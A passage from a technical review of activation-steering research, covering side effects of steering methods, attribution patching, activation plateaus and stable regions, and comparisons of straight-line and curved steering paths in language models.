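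For methods with an adjustable strength, side effects generally grew as the concept was expressed more strongly. No activation-steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects. This result depends little on the weights given to the eleven measures. Yang and colleagues tried a million random weightings, and in more than 99.8% of them no other method beat prompting on both concept expression and side effects. When they drew weightings that mostly concentrated on a few measures, the share was still 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one.

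The numbers below are for 50 concepts in the larger model, with each method at its best overall strength. A language model rated expression, relevance and fluency from 0 to 2, and each number is the change in rating from the unsteered model.

| Method | Gain in expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| ReFT-r1 | 1.24 | 0.91 | 0.22 |
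| Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Linear probe | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Difference of means with shuffled labels | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

A-PSR expressed the concept most strongly of these methods, with a composite side effect of 0.12. Unlike plain activation addition, Yang and colleagues describe it as a learned direction, applied at all layers, whose strength varies with the activation at each token. The difference of means, the usual choice for plain activation addition, lost almost as much relevance as it gained in expression. ReFT-r1, the trained vector that did well in AxBench, expressed the concept strongly only with a large loss of relevance.

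At low strengths, some edits improved scores unrelated to the concept. Yang and colleagues tested this on general knowledge in the smaller model and found that reversing the vector removed some of the gains or turned them into losses. A first-order approximation predicts this pattern, whereas if weak edits acted only as noise, reversing them should make no difference.

The usable range also depends on the input, so a strength that is safe on one kind of text may be too high for another. In the smaller model, Yang and colleagues took the best strength for English prompts and applied it to prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The difference-of-means vector increased expression of the concept by 0.31 on both sets of prompts, but the loss of relevance rose from 0.27 to 0.61 and the loss of fluency from 0.26 to 0.58.

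These results come from one family of models, and most methods were tested at a single layer. Layer 20 is 77% of the way through the smaller model but 48% of the way through the larger one, so differences between the two may reflect the layer's relative depth instead of model size.

### How failure appears in the text

In practice, a strongly steered model often stops answering the user's question while it can still write readable sentences about the trait. Bas and Novak saw this frequently, and in the table above ReFT-r1 lost four times as much relevance as fluency. The pattern is not universal, since the linear probe lost about as much of each. With still stronger edits, the answers become disconnected or repetitive, and the model may produce the same few words whatever the prompt. This agrees with the proof that a normalised transformer's output becomes independent of the prompt at extreme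 steering strengths.

Khan and colleagues checked outputs automatically for three signs of failure: fewer than five tokens, the same token more than 15 times in a row, or an average log-probability below −5 under the unsteered model. The repetition test is necessary because repeated text is easy for a language model to predict and can therefore have low perplexity. At layer 20, about 24% of the outputs showed at least one of these signs.

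Khan and colleagues removed gibberish outputs before calculating refusal rates. This keeps gibberish out of the trait score, but it also lets a feature pass the threshold at a strength where many of its outputs are useless. The gibberish that the filter missed caused a different error, because they detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", which gibberish rarely contains. The search agreed with an independent judge on 78% of outputs overall, but on only 50% at a strength of 20.

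A sweep over steering strengths shows when the text fails but not why. Even in a perfectly linear network, raising α would amplify anything in the steering vector besides the trait, which could eventually overwhelm the prompt. The later layers may also respond nonlinearly to activations far from those they normally receive. Finally, each word the model generates becomes part of its input, so one odd word makes others more likely, and a long answer can become incoherent at a strength where the log-odds of its first word still change linearly with α. Scoring the model on a fixed text removes this last effect. Separating the other two requires shifting an activation by a known amount and measuring how the later layers respond.

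## Perturbation studies of how later layers respond

If later layers respond in proportion to an edit, researchers can predict its effect from the gradient without making the edit. Attribution patching uses this first-order approximation to estimate the results of activation patching. Comparing those estimates with the results of real patches tests the approximation directly.

### Attribution patching

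GPT-2 Small continues the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". In a second prompt Mary gives the bag, and the right answer is "John". Activation patching copies one activation at a time from the first run into the second, with a new run for each, and records how much the logit of "Mary" rises relative to that of "John". Attribution patching replaces all these runs with a formula:

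estimated effect = (a₁ − a₂)·∇M(a₂)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the activations on the first and second prompts, and M is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". One run on each prompt gives the activations, and one backward pass gives the gradients for all of them. Separately patching every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2-XL would take roughly 30,000 times as much compute.

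The formula is the Taylor approximation from the start of the report, with a₂ as the starting point and a₁ − a₂ as the edit. The edit is the difference between two natural activations, so the comparison shows whether the approximation is still accurate for an edit of that size.

In GPT-2 Small, on prompts like these, the estimates agree well with the true effects for individual attention heads and for the full output of most attention and feed-forward layers. They are poor for the first feed-forward layer and for the whole residual stream at a position, but still show roughly where the information travels.

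Normalisation causes much of the error in gradient estimates for patches to the whole stream. Suppose that the score is the first number of the activation after division by its length, and that a patch replaces (3, 4) with (4, −3). The score rises from 0.6 to 0.8. The gradient at (3, 4) is (0.128, −0.096), which gives an estimated rise of 0.8, four times the true rise of 0.2. If the patch moves the activation only a tenth of the way, to (3.1, 3.3), the estimate is 0.08 and the true rise is 0.085. The error depends on the size of the edit relative to the stream, so the estimate for the whole stream fails even near the last layer, where little besides a normalisation and a matrix remains.

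Gradient-based estimates of a patch's effect can also fail in two ways unrelated to normalisation. An attention weight close to zero has almost no gradient, so the estimate misses a patch that would raise the weight to nearly one. The estimate also ignores interactions between features. If a later layer responds only when two features are both present, adding either one alone has no effect, so the two estimates sum to zero even though adding both would change the layer's response.

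Steering can resemble either the accurate or the inaccurate case, depending on the strength of the vector. A weak steering vector changes a small part of the stream, much as one head's output does, while a vector half as long as the activation is closer to a patch of the whole stream. However, the comparison covers only one task in one small model and does not show what happens between the two cases.

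### Plateaus around natural activations

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, moved activations in small steps to see the path between the endpoints. They ran GPT-2 Small on ten-token passages of web text and changed the activation at the last position, just after the first layer. They either moved the activation along a straight line or rotated it from 0° to 180° while keeping its length fixed. They measured the change in the output mainly by KL divergence.

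Rotating an activation in a random direction barely changed the KL divergence until about 40°, the angle produced by adding a perpendicular vector 84% as long as the activation. As a control, the same perturbations were applied to artificial activations drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the natural ones, and the divergence rose immediately. Natural activations therefore seem to sit on a plateau that the artificial ones lack.

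The experiment came out of a theory about superposition, in which every active feature produces weak false signals along the directions that overlap with its own. Later layers would work better if they ignored signals below some threshold, which is a form of error correction. A random perturbation spreads over thousands of features and leaves each of them below its threshold. A perturbation along one feature's direction should cross that feature's threshold at a much smaller size.

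Heimersheim and Mendel had no list of true features, so they moved activations towards other natural activations, and found shorter plateaus than in random directions. This difference between directions has not held up well. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, introduced a better baseline, and Lee (2024) explains that the earlier directions were flawed because computing them involved subtracting the original activation. Moving a fraction α of the way from the original activation a to a target t gives (1 − α)a + αt, which shrinks a as it adds t, so the measured effect mixes the two. Heimersheim later added a note to the first report saying he had become less confident in its result on directions.

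KL divergence is also a doubtful measure here because it grows with the square of a small edit, so its curve starts flat even if every logit is linear in α. In the three-token example, raising α from 0.1 to 5 multiplies the divergence by more than 3,000. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, confirmed the problem in the real model. Perturbations just before the unembedding, where the logits respond almost linearly, still gave a step-like KL curve. The flat shape alone is therefore not evidence that later layers respond nonlinearly, but this objection doesn't affect the contrast with artificial activations, because both curves used the same measure.

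Giglemiani and colleagues therefore measured the straight-line distance between the final-layer activations with and without the edit. Under a first-order approximation, this distance is proportional to the size of the edit. They found that the "plateau" is a sloping line on this measure, and that the curve later turns sharply upwards.

These measurements give a rough range for the linear approximation. On the way from one natural activation to another, the slope of the response differed from its initial value by more than 10% after an average distance of about 12, a fifth of a typical activation's length of 56. The response was steepest at a distance of about 21. On paths rescaled to run exactly from one activation to the other, these points came 30% of the way along and about halfway. Later layers therefore respond in proportion to small edits in these measurements, but the slope at a natural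 activation poorly predicts the effect of an edit that carries the activation into the steeper region, where most of the change happens.

### Activations built from feature directions

Giglemiani and colleagues also asked whether an artificial activation made of the right parts behaves like a natural one. They built activations from sparse autoencoder features in several ways. The crudest method picked features at random. A better one replaced each active feature in a natural activation with another that is active about equally often. The best also copied the angles between the strongest feature and the rest.

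Moving a natural activation towards one of the best imitations had nearly the same effect as moving it towards another natural activation. The steepest change came at a distance of about 22 for imitations and 21 for natural activations, compared with 26 for random targets. These directions also subtract the original activation, so Lee's objection applies to them. But when the perturbations started from the imitations, the plateaus were clearly weaker than those of natural activations and about as weak as those of random points.

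This affects the range assumption because an edit can add a feature the network uses, by a normal amount, and still produce an activation that later layers handle less robustly than any activation produced from text. The combination of features present also matters, and editing along a single direction does not control it.

### Moving from one prompt to another

How later layers respond along the path between two real prompts' activations depends on how different the prompts are. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took pairs of prompts that differ only in their last token. They replaced the activation after the first layer with a mixture of the two prompts' activations, going from one to the other in 50 steps, and recorded how far the final activation moved.

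In a model with half a billion parameters, the distance rose almost linearly for "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust". It stayed nearly level, jumped, and levelled off again for "the street was very" and "the street was in", which call for different kinds of next word. Janiak and colleagues infer that similar prompts share a stable region and dissimilar prompts lie in different regions. The illustration is based on three pairs of each kind, and the contrast was weaker in larger models of the same family.

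They also plotted the difference between the logits of the two prompts' most probable next tokens, "quiet" and "a" in the example above. It followed a similar curve. That difference is a log-odds, so neither the softmax nor the KL divergence can have caused the jump.

On 1,000 pairs of unrelated book passages, the jump was sharper in larger models, up to 7 billion parameters, and grew sharper during training. Models with random weights gave nearly straight lines, so stable regions come from training rather than from nonlinear layers alone. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families, but Gemma was an exception.

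### Where the sharp edges come from

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, traced the jump through GPT-2 Large. They varied the layer at which they mixed the activations and the layer at which they measured the result. The plateaus became flatter and the edge steeper as the number of layers between the two increased.

Several mildly nonlinear layers can together produce a sharp transition. Suppose that each layer maps a position x between two activations to 3x² − 2x³, which leaves 0, ½ and 1 unchanged and moves every other point slightly towards the nearer end. A point 30% of the way along moves to 22% after one layer, 12% after two, 4% after three and 0.5% after four. Each layer is close to linear near the midpoint, but it multiplies the slope there by 1.5, so after ten layers the curve is about 58 times as steep as at the start.

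Shinkle and Heimersheim tested which part of the model causes the plateaus by holding the attention outputs fixed at their average over the whole path, then doing the same with the feed-forward outputs. Fixing attention changed little, while fixing the feed-forward outputs removed the plateaus completely. A version of the model without normalisation showed almost the same plateaus as the original. This version was an ordinary GPT-2 Large that was trained further after its normalisation was removed, so other parts may have taken over a role normalisation had played. Even so, the plateaus are a different nonlinearity from the one normalisation causes. Normalisation limits the effect of very large edits, as the proof about extreme steering strengths shows, whereas plateaus appear at the distance between ordinary activations and depend on the feed-forward parts.

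### Rotating activations towards feature directions

The prediction about single features needed a better test than movement towards other activations. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotate an activation a through an angle θ towards a chosen direction:

a(θ) = cos θ · a + sin θ · ‖a‖ · d

where d is the direction's component at right angles to a, rescaled to length one. The rotation keeps the length constant, and d no longer contains any of the original activation. In the main experiment they edited the last token of five-token web passages at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B, and measured the distance between edited and unedited activations at the second-to-last layer. They took the median over 30 passages.

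They compared pure directions with mixtures of two, because a direction can be sensitive for many reasons and comparing the angles for different directions would not settle the question. For each pair, they found the largest response to each direction and set a threshold at half the smaller of the two. They called the angle at which the response crosses this threshold the plateau-breaking angle. It marks a substantial change in the later layers, well after the response has begun.

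Let x and y be the parts of an edit along the two directions, each divided by the amount at which that direction alone reaches the threshold. The mixtures that just reach the threshold then lie on a curve

xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

and the experiment estimates p. If p = 2, the curve is a circle, and a mixture needs the same total size as a pure direction. If p is larger, the mixture has to be larger too. At the extreme, each direction has its own independent threshold, and an even mixture needs to be 41% larger before either part reaches it.

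The candidate features were differences of means for 33 concepts (such as gender, wealth, human languages and programming languages), common sparse autoencoder features, and directions found by searching for the largest effect on later activations. The strictest of the three controls averaged 30 differences between randomly paired activations, which is how a difference of means is computed but without the concept. The last column below is calculated from p using the formula.

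| Direction | Mean p (95% interval) | Extra size for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 2.42 (2.29 to 2.62) | 6% |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 2.28 (2.14 to 2.47) | 4% |
| Found by search | 2.21 (2.01 to 2.42) | 3% |
| Random differences | 2.05 (2.00 to 2.10) | 1% |
| Main directions of variation | 2.03 (1.94 to 2.12) | 0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 (2.00 to 2.07) | 0.5% |

The difference between features and controls also appeared for differences of means in five other models, at later layers, with other measures of the response, and when the experimenters added a vector instead of rotating. Mean p stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 in all these variations. When the experimenters gradually turned the concept directions towards random ones, p fell from about 2.4 to 2. In a small artificial network whose true features are known, p was 3 to 3.4 along those features and fell in the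 same way. The values in language models may therefore be low because the candidate directions only approximate the real features.

The effect is also small, since a 6% increase in the required size is far below what a network with a separate threshold for each feature would produce. A linear response could also explain it. If two directions have partly opposing effects on the later layers, a mixture has less effect than either direction alone, and a cosine of −0.11 between the effects would be enough to require the extra 6%. Such opposition would have to be common among concept directions and absent from the controls, which is possible but would still need explaining.

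Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret the exponent p cautiously. Plateaus might reflect a general robustness acquired in training, or a tendency to pull activations back towards the surface where natural ones lie. In preliminary work, a search for directions with a high p found some that did not otherwise behave like features. The response also varied between inputs. For the wealth and gender directions, the effect at a given angle exceeded that of a random direction for most passages, but in some cases for only 63%.

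### Regions that attract activations

A plateau means that a group of nearby activations ends up with similar outputs, so the layers must be bringing them closer together. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, measured this compression along circles. Each circle is centred on the origin and passes through an activation x, so every point on it has the same length:

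γ(θ) = ‖x‖ (x̂ cos θ + u sin θ)

where x̂ is x rescaled to length one and u is a unit vector at right angles to it. They send every point of the circle through several layers and calculate how fast the output moves as θ increases. A low speed means that the layers squeeze neighbouring points together, and a high speed means that they pull them apart. They had first tried straight lines, but the points far out on a line were so long that the layers added almost the same vector to all of them.

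In Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the speed was low around natural activations and peaked about 90° away on either side. This pattern alone is weak evidence of an attracting region, because a linear map can also make the speed rise and fall by turning a circle into an ellipse. Artificial activations also lay in similar low-speed stretches.

Circles through two natural activations gave a clearer result. Each activation lay in its own low-speed region, with a faster stretch, or barrier, between them, as if the layers were pushing the two apart. A linear map cannot produce this pattern, because it turns the circle into an ellipse whose slowest points are always 180° apart. Pairs of artificial activations mostly shared one region, even when they had the mean and covariance of natural ones. The barrier's height distinguished natural pairs from artificial ones with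 an AUROC of 0.94 to nearly 1.00. In Llama, the barrier appeared across only four layers, 16 to 19, so sharp boundaries don't require an edit at the start of the network.

Natural and artificial activations also changed length differently. Natural activations grew moderately as they passed through the layers, whereas many artificial ones shrank at first. After more layers, the artificial ones grew at nearly the natural rate. Finlayson and colleagues take this as a sign that the network gradually corrects them, although a return to normal growth does not show that the resulting text is right.

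### Choosing a strength for each input

If natural activations lie in separate regions, steering should work best when it moves an activation into the target region but not past it. Finlayson and colleagues tested this with an English-to-Chinese vector, the difference between mean activations on English and Chinese Wikipedia at layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B. They found two low-speed regions along this direction. The model mostly produced English tokens from activations in the first region and Chinese tokens from those in the second.

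Their method follows the circle from each activation to the lowest-speed point in the direction of Chinese, and sets the strength so that the edit lands there. If the only other region lies in the opposite direction, which often means the output is already Chinese, they leave the activation alone. They compared this method with the raw vector at full strength, a fixed strength tuned on 1,000 examples, and an ideal strength chosen for each input by looking at the output. The test used 10,000 English tokens from Wikipedia, the source of the tuning data, and 10,000 from other web pages. The table gives the share of most probable next tokens that were not Chinese, excluding punctuation and other language-neutral tokens.

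| Strength | Wikipedia | Other web text |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, untuned | 17.2% | 18.7% |
| Fixed, tuned | 11.2% | 8.2% |
| Set for each input by region | 10.6% | 6.6% |
| Ideal for each input | 4.4% | 3.9% |

On Wikipedia, tuning a single strength removed 6 percentage points of failures, and setting it for each input removed only another 0.6. The 19% reduction in the paper's introduction matches the other web text, where the failure rate fell from 8.2% to 6.6%, while the corresponding reduction on Wikipedia is about 6%. Both improvements are statistically significant, and the method needs tuning data only for a fallback used on fewer than 0.5% of inputs. This limited need for tuning data may matter more in practice than the gain on familiar text.

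The bottom row is harder to reconcile with the theory. The ideal strengths cut failures on Wikipedia to less than half the tuned vector's rate, so the best strength clearly differs from input to input. But using the low-speed point captured only about a tenth of that possible gain on Wikipedia, and a bit more than a third on other text. The regions exist and are somewhat relevant to steering, but their centres are mostly not the best targets. The ideal strengths have an unfair advantage, since choosing them requires knowing the result. Some activations, mainly in the middle of a word, did not yield Chinese at any strength.

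### Rotation and change of length

The rotation experiments keep an activation's length fixed, but ordinary steering does not. Adding a perpendicular vector as long as the activation turns it by 45° and makes it 41% longer. Rotating by 45° at constant length instead shrinks the part of the activation unrelated to the concept to 71% of its original length.

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separate these two effects. They tested seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity, editing activations three quarters of the way through each model. Linear probes on activations rescaled to length one, which leaves only direction, were about as accurate as probes on the original activations, while probes given only the length did little better than chance. For these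 concepts, at least, the models do not store the information in the activation's length, unlike the small recurrent networks, which stored positions that way.

They then gave every token's activation the same cosine with the steering direction, either by adding as much of the vector as needed or by rotating the activation at constant length. The two resulting activations point in the same direction and differ only in length. At a cosine of 0.7 (about 46° from the steering direction), rotation raised perplexity on unrelated text much more than addition did and lowered MMLU scores further. Making the rotated activation 20% longer cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while scores for the intended behaviour changed by at most about 2.5 percentage points. This was the largest increase they tried, so the best length may be greater.

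Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation leaves more room for information besides the concept. Length may also matter because most later layers add their output to the unnormalised stream, so each addition is smaller relative to a longer stream. If the later layers respond badly to an unusual activation, lengthening it would then reduce the damage. Neither explanation has been tested directly yet.

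In another comparison, the experimenters added the same multiple of the vector to every token, and restoring the original length hardly changed the results. How much length matters therefore depends on how the edit distributes strength over tokens, and a strong edit that forces every token to the same angle may be the harder case. The experiments used one layer per model and one type of steering vector, but they give another reason not to compare edits by α alone, because the same α turns an activation by a different amount if it already points partly towards the concept.

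### Why some responses look flat and others smooth

Sharp edges between stable regions seem to contradict experiments in which log-odds shift smoothly with steering strength. Bigelow and colleagues, for instance, predicted persona probabilities at new strengths from a model in which the log-odds are linear in α. Differences in measurement explain some of the disagreement. Even when the logits are linear, a KL curve looks like a step, and the most probable token changes abruptly where two logit lines cross. But Janiak and colleagues found a jump in the logit difference, which is a measure of log-odds, so the two findings can still conflict when the measure is the same.

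Averaging could explain that conflict. If log-odds jump at a different strength for each prompt, their average can still form a straight line, just as a gradual decline in average coherence can hide abrupt failures. Bigelow and colleagues fit their curves to averages, so their results cannot rule this out. The plateau studies also report medians and averages, but in many of their paths the jump occurs near the midpoint between two activations, so averaging preserves it.

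The response also depends on which layer is edited. Most of the plateau experiments edit the network after its first or second layer, which leaves the most layers to sharpen a boundary, whereas researchers usually add steering vectors near the middle. When Janiak and colleagues moved the edit from the first to the seventh layer of a 28-layer model, the curves became smoother but kept a marked jump. The barriers in the middle of Llama are consistent with this result, so a later edit should soften the boundaries without removing them.

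Finally, the paths differ. Moving between unrelated prompts replaces the whole activation, as in the patches that attribution patching estimates badly. A moderate steering vector changes a smaller part of the activation and may stay within one region, where the response is nearly linear. The near-linear curves between "mist" and "dust" fit this explanation. To separate it from the effect of averaging, an experimenter could steer single prompts in fine steps at several layers and plot each prompt's log-odds separately. Straight curves would mean that the edits stayed within a region, while curves with steps at different strengths would mean that the smoothness came from averaging.

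## Comparisons of straight-line and curved edits

If the average activations for a concept's values lie along a curve, a straight-line edit from one value to another passes through points off that curve. To test whether this affects the model's behaviour, researchers fit a curve through the averages, move an activation along it, and compare the model's outputs with those along the straight line.

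### Seven days on a circle

Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle in activation space. Sunday lies next to Monday, so no straight line can put the days in the right order. They also wrote points on the circle into a model's activations to test whether the model uses the circle.

Suppose the activations for the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0) and each following day 51.4° further counterclockwise. Tuesday is then at (0.62, 0.78), and the vector from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). If this vector represented "one day later", adding it to any day's activation would rotate the activation by the same 51.4° and leave it at radius 1.

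| Starting day | Turn | New radius |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | +51° | 1.00 |
| Tuesday | +30° | 1.58 |
| Wednesday | +6° | 1.86 |
| Thursday | −18° | 1.76 |
| Friday | −41° | 1.32 |
| Saturday | −59° | 0.63 |
| Sunday | +51° | 0.25 |

The edit works only for Monday. It turns Thursday back towards Wednesday and pushes it far outside the circle. Sunday ends up in Monday's direction but close to the centre. No other fixed vector would do better on all seven days, because moving round a circle requires a different displacement at each point. Multiplying the activation by a rotation matrix, which is a linear operation, would move every day forward correctly.

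No fixed vector can move every day forward by one step on the circle, but a fixed vector can move every day toward a chosen day, such as Monday. The seven points add up to zero, so the mean of the other six days is −1/6 of Monday's point, and the difference-of-means vector for Monday is (1.17, 0). Adding twice this vector (α = 2) to Thursday gives (1.43, 0.43), which is 17° from Monday's direction. With a large enough α, every starting day ends up in almost exactly Monday's direction.

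The straight line from Monday to Thursday has its midpoint at (0.05, 0.22), only 22% of the way from the centre to the circle. An activation there contains only weak information about the day. Still, a flat circle alone does not imply disorderly outputs. If each day's logit is ten times the dot product of the activation with that day's point, the day closest in angle has the highest logit. The angle increases all along the line, so the most probable day would change from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday. At the midpoint, Tuesday and Wednesday would have about 40% each.

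A direct jump from Monday to Thursday requires something more, such as a separate direction for each day. If the seven days had directions at right angles to one another, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday would contain half of each and nothing of Tuesday or Wednesday.

### Steering along a fitted curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared straight and curved paths in Llama 3.1 8B. They used four tasks that require a small addition, such as "What day is four days after Monday?" The answers are weekdays, months, letters or ages from 10 to 100. They recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt at layer 28 of 32, late enough for the model to have computed the answer.

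They first reduced the activations to the 64 directions in which they varied most. They averaged the activations for each correct answer and drew a smooth curve (a cubic spline) exactly through the averages. This curve, called the activation manifold for the task, is a closed loop for weekdays and months and an open line for letters and ages.

They fitted a second curve to the outputs. For each answer, they averaged the model's probability distributions over the possible answers, with a single extra entry for all other tokens combined. When the model gives Friday the highest probability, it gives most of the rest to Thursday and Saturday, so the outputs for weekdays also form a loop in the right order. Distances along the two curves correlated at 0.89 to 0.999. Straight-line distances between activations matched the distances between outputs less well, with correlations from 0.89 for weekdays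 down to 0.36 for ages.

The test of behavioural effects used up to 50 pairs of start and end values per task. For each pair, the activation was replaced with 50 successive points along either the curve or the straight line, and the outputs were averaged over 16 prompts. Along the curve, probability moved steadily through neighbouring values, for example from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday, whereas along the straight line it jumped between non-neighbouring values. Near the middle of the line, unrelated tokens sometimes had more total probability than any single value of the concept.

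The study calls an output natural if it is close to one that the model produces without an edit. At each of the 50 points, the distance between the output p and the closest distribution q on the output curve is

−log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

The distance between two outputs is zero if they are identical. An output that splits its probability evenly between Monday and Thursday is 0.35 away from one that puts all its probability on Monday. Wurgaft and colleagues add up the distances along each path, so a lower total means more natural outputs.

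| Task | Along the curve | Along the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The straight line's total was about 2.8 times as high on average. On weekdays, it was only 0.93. Fewer than three points split evenly between Monday and Thursday would produce that total, so the outputs were close to natural for most of the way. On ages, it would take 39 such points out of 50. Straight edits were therefore a minor problem for weekdays, which have seven values, but a serious one for ages, which have 91.

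### Shared endpoints and unequal edits

The straight and curved paths start and end at the same averages, apart from a difference in how the experiment inserted them. An experimenter who wants the model to answer "Thursday" instead of "Monday" can go directly to the endpoint, so the shape of the path doesn't matter. The result matters for intermediate values, as when someone expects half the steering strength to produce half the change, such as an age halfway between 20 and 60. It does not cover strengths above 1, which ordinary activation addition often uses and which take an activation past the endpoint.

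The curve also has a built-in advantage because it passes exactly through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday. Inserting those points is similar to activation patching from prompts with those answers. A chain of short straight lines through the same averages would also include these points. The comparison is therefore good evidence that intermediate activations should resemble natural ones, but weak evidence that the exact shape of the curve between the averages matters.

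The edits also differ in how much of the activation they replace. Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the whole activation with a mixture of two averages on the straight path, but on the curved path they replaced only the part within the 64 directions and kept the rest of the prompt's own activation. Losing the rest may cause some of the unnatural outputs on the straight path. Attracting regions in the later layers could also turn a steady movement into a jump, though few layers follow layer 28 to produce this effect.

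### From outputs back to activations

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran a reverse test, which avoids the curve's built-in advantage. They chose 20 successive distributions along the output curve and searched for activations that would make the model produce them. The search started from the straight line and did not use the fitted activation curve, although it was confined to 32 of the 64 directions. They measured how closely the resulting path followed the activation curve, using an R² that equals 1 for a perfect match.

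| Task | Path found by the search | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The search for natural outputs found a path that bent towards natural activations. This supports a link between the two curves more strongly than the forward test does, because the search did not reward following the activation curve. The path matched that curve only partly, especially for ages. Either other activations can produce similar outputs, or the search stopped before it found the best path.

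Two further experiments tested less familiar concepts. In one, the prompt was a random walk of 2,048 words on a 5×5 grid, where each position had an arbitrary word such as "film" or "rain". The model could not have memorised this arrangement in training and had to learn it from the prompt. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a curved surface to the activations. Moving along one of the surface's two coordinates changed the position in one dimension of the grid and left the other nearly unchanged, while straight paths again produced jumps. Curved representations are therefore not limited to calendars and number lines.

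The other experiment used a small video model trained to predict the next frame of Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car has to build up speed to escape a valley. The activations for different car positions lie on a curve that almost closes, so the activations for the wall on the left and the goal on the right are close together. Moving an activation in a straight line between two positions produced predicted frames with a blurred or ambiguous car, which then jumped to the end position. Moving the activation along the curve made the car climb the hill smoothly.

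These frames are better evidence than the correlation of 0.99 that Wurgaft and colleagues report between distances along the two curves for this model. They calculated the "output" distribution from the activation's distances to the average activation for each position, so much of the second curve's shape comes from the first. A linear probe predicted the car's position with an R² of about 0.95, but straight edits between positions failed halfway.

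### Paths from a learned measure of distance

To fit a curve through averages, an experimenter must know the concept's values, label each prompt with one of them and put the values in order. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, try to find curved paths without labels for individual prompts. Their idea is to measure a path by how much it changes the model's outputs. If J(h) is the matrix of derivatives of the square roots of the output probabilities with respect to the activation, a small step d has the length

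‖J(h)d‖

A step that leaves the output unchanged has length zero. In practice, every step gets a small extra length so that the shortest path is well defined. J changes from place to place, so the shortest path between two activations may be curved. It would be a straight line if every direction counted equally everywhere.

Calculating J at every point is slow, so Oozeer and colleagues train a small encoder network to replace that calculation. The encoder converts each set of activations into a shorter list of numbers. They train it so that the distances between these lists match the distances between the model's outputs. Training requires a fixed list of possible answers, such as the seven days of the week, but no label for each prompt.

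They tested the method on the same four tasks in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. The set-up differs from the earlier study's, so the scores below can be compared only with one another. Lower scores again mean more natural outputs.

| Task | Straight line | Fitted curve | Learned measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 |
| Months | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 |
| Letters | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 |
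| Ages | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 |

The learned measure gave the most natural outputs for weekdays and months and the least natural ones for letters and ages. The straight line and the fitted curve scored almost the same in every case. On weekdays, both had too little effect on the model to show which shape steers better, so the weekday result cannot test whether the fitted curve's advantage reproduces. A weekday was the most probable token at only 4% to 5% of the points on these paths, and the target day was the most probable token at the end for only 29% of pairs. With the learned measure, the figures were 100% and 76%.

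The methods also edited different amounts of the activation. The straight line and the fitted curve changed only 64 directions, while the learned method replaced all 4,096 numbers. Oozeer and colleagues tried 22 versions of their encoder restricted to the 64 directions, and none steered better than the straight line. The improvement may therefore come from replacing the whole activation rather than from curving the path. Testing a straight path through the whole activation would distinguish between these explanations, and Oozeer and colleagues list this test as one of the most direct follow-up experiments.

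For weekdays, they also calculated J exactly, which took about three minutes per pair instead of 30 seconds. The resulting paths differed from the encoder's by an average of 0.2% of the distance between the endpoints. They take this as evidence that the encoder is a good substitute for the exact calculation, but the two paths would also agree if both stayed close to a straight line.

Oozeer and colleagues claim only that a useful approximation to a smooth manifold exists, not that a truly smooth one does. Their weekday data contain 49 distinct facts, each in 21 wordings. To motivate their sample sizes, they cite a theorem that assumes independent samples and little noise, but they consider these assumptions unverified and probably false for their data. They trained the encoder behind their main results from only one random starting point per task, and they leave open whether insufficient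 training explains the unnatural paths for letters and ages. On ages, the learned path visited 14% of the values between the two endpoints, compared with 95% for the fitted curve, so a curved path can still skip most intermediate values.

### Curveball steering

Weekdays and ages have a known order, but experimenters more often want to steer behaviours such as power-seeking. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure curvature for such behaviours by comparing the geodesic distance, which is the length of the shortest path that follows the data, with the straight-line distance. On the circle of weekdays, the arc from Monday to Thursday is 2.69 long and the straight line is 1.95, a ratio of 1.38. The ratio would be 1 if the points lay on a straight line.

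To estimate the ratio, Raval and colleagues trained autoencoders, networks that compress activations into a few coordinates and then reconstruct them. They sampled 500 pairs of activations for each of four behaviours. The ratios differed between behaviours, and many were well above 1. Raval and colleagues conclude that the linearity hypothesis fails for these activations.

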